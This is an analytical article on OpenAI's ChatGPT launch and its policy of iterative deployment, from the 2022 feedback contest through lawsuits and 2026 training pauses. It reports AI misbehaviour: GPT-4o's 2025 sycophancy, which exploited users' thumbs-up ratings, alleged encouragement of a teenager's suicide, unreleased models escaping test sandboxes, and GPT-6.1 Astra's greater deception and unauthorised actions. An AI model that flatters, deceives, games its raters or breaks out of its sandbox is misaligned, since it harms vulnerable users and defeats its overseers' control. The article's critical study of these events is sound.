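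OpenAI modelled its contest partly on bug bounties, payments that software companies make to outsiders who report security flaws. The post cites both an Algorithmic Justice League report on applying the idea to algorithmic harms and a similar competition Twitter ran in 2021. The contest was open from 30 November to 31 December 2022, according to the official rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022). Three OpenAI employees were to judge the entries in January, giving equal weight to insight into harm in ordinary use, novelty or a better understanding of the system, and new ways to gather feedback from more people.

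Up to 20 entrants could win $500 each in API credits, so the contest cost OpenAI at most $10,000 in credit for its own service. Unlike a typical bug bounty, which stays open and pays for each valid flaw, the contest ran for a month, capped the number of prizes and did not commit OpenAI to fixing anything. It also excluded under-18s and residents of several places, including Italy, Brazil and Quebec. Under the rules, OpenAI could publish winning entries and would send a list of winners to anyone who emailed for it within 60 days of the close. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders cannot judge what it learned from the contest.

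### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its December 2022 release notes that ChatGPT had become less likely to refuse questions. In January 2023 it announced two updates that it said would improve factual accuracy, but gave no figures. Heaven reported in March 2023 that OpenAI was also training ChatGPT to resist attacks generated by another chatbot. The release notes did not link any of these changes to particular user reports.

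The best-known figure came with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI said that in its internal tests GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it credited lessons from both ChatGPT and its own adversarial testing. The improvement was probably real and large, but the figure is relative. GPT-4 would have answered 1.8% of such requests if GPT-3.5 had answered 10%, and 9% if GPT-3.5 had answered half. GPT-4 was also a stronger base model with months of additional safety work, so the 82% does not measure what user feedback contributed. The figure also covers requests that OpenAI had already decided to forbid, not the unforeseen harm in ordinary use that the company had asked about in the post.

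### The flattering update of April 2025

User feedback later caused a fault in GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. After OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025, it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

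OpenAI concluded that the problem came partly from a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. It later called that the wrong decision. In its first, shorter explanation, which Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

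Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting quirks in the people who judge it instead of giving better answers. This is the same over-optimization, with millions of users in place of hired labellers. A rating records whether someone liked a reply at the time. A person whose delusion or anger ChatGPT has just endorsed may well press thumbs-up, so this harm could register as a success in the channel that OpenAI opened in 2022 to find harm.

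OpenAI responded quickly and with unusual candour. It promised to test specifically for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These changes are reasonable, but they also reduce the influence of user feedback, in which OpenAI had placed much of its hope when it launched ChatGPT.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

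On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, given him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so his case concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and an allegation that OpenAI had technology to cut off users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI's failure was more in how it responded to danger than in how it detected it.

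OpenAI published a post the same day on safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocked content and how easily users could reach emergency services. It acknowledged that its safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls in September. In October it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said that a new update had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

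In court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Part of the dispute is whether a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot for months is misuse or the ordinary use OpenAI had asked about in 2022. For a free product open to the public, ordinary use seems the more accurate description, though that does not settle who is liable.

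More suits followed. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, joined Raine and 11 other California cases in one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused the cases until a trial judge took over. By August that judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

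Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states cite encouragement of violence, suicide and delusions, and treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they repeat one argument and do not reflect eight separate investigations.

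Some of the alleged harms would have been hard for the 2022 filter to detect. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT gave a woman a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died, says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A self-harm filter is unlikely to flag either word.

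OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The Raine case remains pending in San Francisco. KQED wrote on 1 December 2026 that families there are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

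## How the launch became OpenAI's main example of iterative deployment

OpenAI's defence of the launch predates these lawsuits. In the post, OpenAI called ChatGPT "the latest step" in its iterative deployment of AI systems and said that experience with GPT-3 and Codex had shaped the safeguards. In later statements, OpenAI has cited the launch as proof that the policy works.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex

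OpenAI first released a language model in stages in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release lets a company see what people do with a weaker model before it publishes a stronger one. Caution made particular sense for GPT-2 because OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy, and a company can't take weights back once others have downloaded them.

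With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through its API, so it could watch for misuse and cut customers off. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) describes the results. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. It caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3, but often in ways it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's outputs because it assumed propagandists wanted long articles. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

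OpenAI could hardly have learned these things in a laboratory, but it learned them through a more cautious process than it used for ChatGPT. The same document lists risk analysis before release, a small group of first users, pilots of new uses, limits on usage and reviews afterwards. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both began as private betas, and OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list only after it had become more confident that it could catch misuse. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone with an account after a small private trial. The public also used ChatGPT directly, not through outside developers whose plans OpenAI could review.

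OpenAI admitted in the same document that it had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, and so had filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it otherwise might have. Eight months later, it again described a system as research, but this time it opened that system, ChatGPT, to everyone.

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI made its fullest case for the policy once ChatGPT was a success. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the company defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. The argument rests on four premises:

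- AI will improve through a series of stronger systems, and the first AGI will be one point along the way.
- The stakes are lower now than they will be later, so mistakes cost less.
- Lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.
- People and institutions need time, and first-hand experience, to adapt.

If all four are true, releasing each system in turn is safer than working in private and then releasing something far more powerful. OpenAI said this approach would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

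OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) contains the company's most specific claim about what it learned from ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that answers users flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. This supports the premise that lessons carry over, at least from one model to the next. But like the 82% figure for disallowed requests, the 40% also reflects GPT-4's stronger base model and months of other safety work. OpenAI (2023) again credited iterative deployment with improving its safety practices, in more general terms, in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for tracking catastrophic risks.

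The premises support small steps but don't settle how quickly one step should follow another. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten soon after OpenAI's text, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

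ChatGPT was a very small step in ability, because developers could already use similar models, but it was probably the largest step OpenAI has ever taken in the number of people reached. Because the premise about adaptation concerns people, the launch is a poor example of gradual change by that standard.

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say how it would determine that they had. It named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one such harm.

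### The "Rorschach test" and the dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, attributed the disagreement over ChatGPT to different forecasts of AI progress. OpenAI said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, when systems that solved toy problems would become able to change the world. On that view, the right way to practise for AGI was to treat current systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress, in which a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. It called the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test for many in the field" because people saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on whether they expected sudden or gradual progress.

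OpenAI's two categories describe part of the disagreement. If the first dangerous system will be unlike anything before it, experience with ChatGPT is of little use. But a person can expect gradual progress and still object to the launch because each release speeds up the next, leaving less time to learn from each one. Alexander makes this objection, which fits neither category.

That same month on X, Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, disputed the company's account of GPT-2. Brundage, who had worked on the release, said it was entirely consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage also argued that nothing about the release had assumed a sudden jump, and worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof so that anyone urging caution would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

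The sequence of releases in 2019 supports Brundage, and OpenAI's chief executive has since come close to agreeing. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that nervousness about GPT-2's weights "led to us discovering the strategy of iterative deployment", and ranked the strategy among the most important things OpenAI had figured out. Altman also called the worry "misplaced" in retrospect, but that is a weak argument against the original decision. OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 how little misuse there would be, publication was irreversible, and the caution delayed full release by only nine months. OpenAI's view of the episode still matters, because a company that regards its early caution as an error may ask for stronger evidence before it is cautious again.

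### Whether the launch sped up a race

Critics of the launch also say that it rushed rivals and used up some of the time for adaptation that the policy promised. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, and said that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting".

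The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft presented the new Bing a day later. Bing's chatbot soon threatened users. It is hard to say how much any of this hastened the arrival of dangerous systems, since several companies already had comparable language models and would probably have released chatbots at some point.

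Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that. Suppose that without the launch there would be $T$ years to prepare for dangerous AI. The launch removes $s$ of those years but makes each remaining year $r$ times as productive, because researchers and governments have a real system to study. The launch then helps overall if

$$r(T-s) > T, \quad\text{or}\quad r > \frac{T}{T-s}$$

Astral Codex Ten cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, cutting the time left from twenty years to eight. If the launch had caused the whole change, each remaining year would need to be 2.5 times as productive to make up for the lost time. If it had removed only one year, an improvement of just over 5% would be enough, which is easy to believe given how much attention ChatGPT drew to the subject. The number of years lost to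 the launch is unknown, but it must be well below twelve. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted, and ChatGPT was only one of the advances they were reacting to.

The arithmetic also gives every year equal value, which is inconsistent with OpenAI's argument. In a February 2023 passage preserved in an AI Alignment Forum copy, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said that many of its staff thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Starting early leaves less of a "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power that a new method could suddenly exploit. Alexander suggested two further arguments that OpenAI might have in mind. A leading lab could save its lead for later and slow down when there are dangerous systems to study. An early scare might also prompt governments to act while there was still time.

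All of these arguments hold only if certain conditions are met later. A lab can use a lead to work on safety only if it still has one, and Alexander pointed out that competitors had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months. The lab must also be willing to slow down at that point. OpenAI did slow down in 2026, which counts in its favour, though it complained that this had put it at a disadvantage.

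### Planning, consent and what carries over

ChatGPT attracted many times more users than OpenAI's staff expected, which makes the launch an awkward example of a planned step. OpenAI can answer that it deploys systems in order to discover such surprises. In 2023 it wrote that most expert predictions had been wrong and that this made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". No internal test would have revealed the demand for ChatGPT. Still, a careful trial includes a plan for unexpected results, and a waiting list like the one for DALL·E 2 would have been enough. In April 2023 OpenAI wrote that it released systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people", which describes the release of GPT-3 much better than that of ChatGPT.

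A different complaint is that users took part in a test without clearly agreeing to it. The launch post warned of false answers and asked for feedback, so an attentive user knew that the system was unfinished. But it did not mention that OpenAI would train models on users' conversations, which the April 2023 text describes as one of the ways ChatGPT improves. Later that month, nearly five months after the launch, OpenAI added a setting to turn this training off. OpenAI required users to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, but in April it was still "looking into verification options". Italy's data protection authority had just ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for the training.

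OpenAI replies that people can have an informed say in how AI develops only if they have used it. This is a reasonable answer for adults who chose to try ChatGPT, but a weaker one for people who were affected by it without using it, such as teachers who began to receive essays written by ChatGPT.

The premise that lessons from earlier models carry over to later ones is perhaps the hardest to judge. Alexander drew a comparison with the 1970s, when a researcher who wanted to make AI safe could have studied industrial robot arms and learned nothing useful. Work on stopping chatbots from saying offensive things may be similarly unhelpful for controlling systems that can invent weapons. OpenAI accepts part of this and calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

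What OpenAI learned about people from GPT-3 and ChatGPT will probably stay useful longer than what it learned about the models, because spammers will try to misuse any system and people in distress will confide in it. But the ChatGPT of 2022 could only write text, so its users could not have discovered whether a later model that could run programs and use networks would break out of its test environment.

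### Stricter conditions in 2026

On 18 August 2026, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment for tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

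Altman had allowed for such pauses in April, when he wrote in the principles that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that there would be periods when it had to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Staged release had also returned, this time at the government's request. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* in June that the Trump administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns.

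On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models. Reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

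The decision was stricter than the one in 2022, though perhaps not by as much as it looks. Schulman's condition for launching ChatGPT was that it be safer than the language models already available, and a model that deceives people more than its predecessors might fail that condition too. The larger change is that OpenAI had tests that could reveal the problem and held back a planned release because of the results. Jackson credited the company for this but objected that a private business should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

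OpenAI also began to set conditions for stages before any release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved the model, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company aspires to develop such documents into "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research, tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour when its own staff use it, and protects against misuse at scale when it deploys the model externally.

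This departs substantially from the policy OpenAI described in 2022, when it learned from releasing models. A model still in training has no outside users to report its faults, so OpenAI has to find them through its own tests and monitoring. The public also learns about failures inside the company mostly when OpenAI discloses them, whereas anyone could find and publish ChatGPT's errors on its first day.

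On 30 November 2026, four years after the launch, Altman wrote on X that AI had come a long way from the "bumbling preview" of 2022 (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). He was excited about the next four years but had more reservations than before. The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman, Brockman and the company. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that the industry must keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This rule would apply to every leading lab so that cautious ones did not fall behind.

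To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of 10%, its perplexity is 10. At 20%, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better. A lab can calculate perplexity long before release, which makes it suitable for rules about training. But it doesn't measure whether a model deceives people, which was the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, or how many people will use it. ChatGPT probably wouldn't have crossed any perplexity threshold. OpenAI does say the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

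The proposal keeps the step-by-step approach of iterative deployment and the idea that experience should change the rules. OpenAI had already suggested some of the proposal in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, including independent audits before releases, limits on the growth of computing power for new models, and public standards for stopping a training run. In 2022 OpenAI released a system and expected to learn afterwards how to make it safer, whereas under the 2026 proposal a lab must show that its safeguards are good enough before it builds or releases something more capable.

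OpenAI has not supplied the details that would determine how much this restrains anyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is fair about the limits, since a limit that has no number and can always move is compatible with almost any pace of development, but it is too harsh on the demand for safeguards, which could stop a lab if someone outside it judged the evidence.
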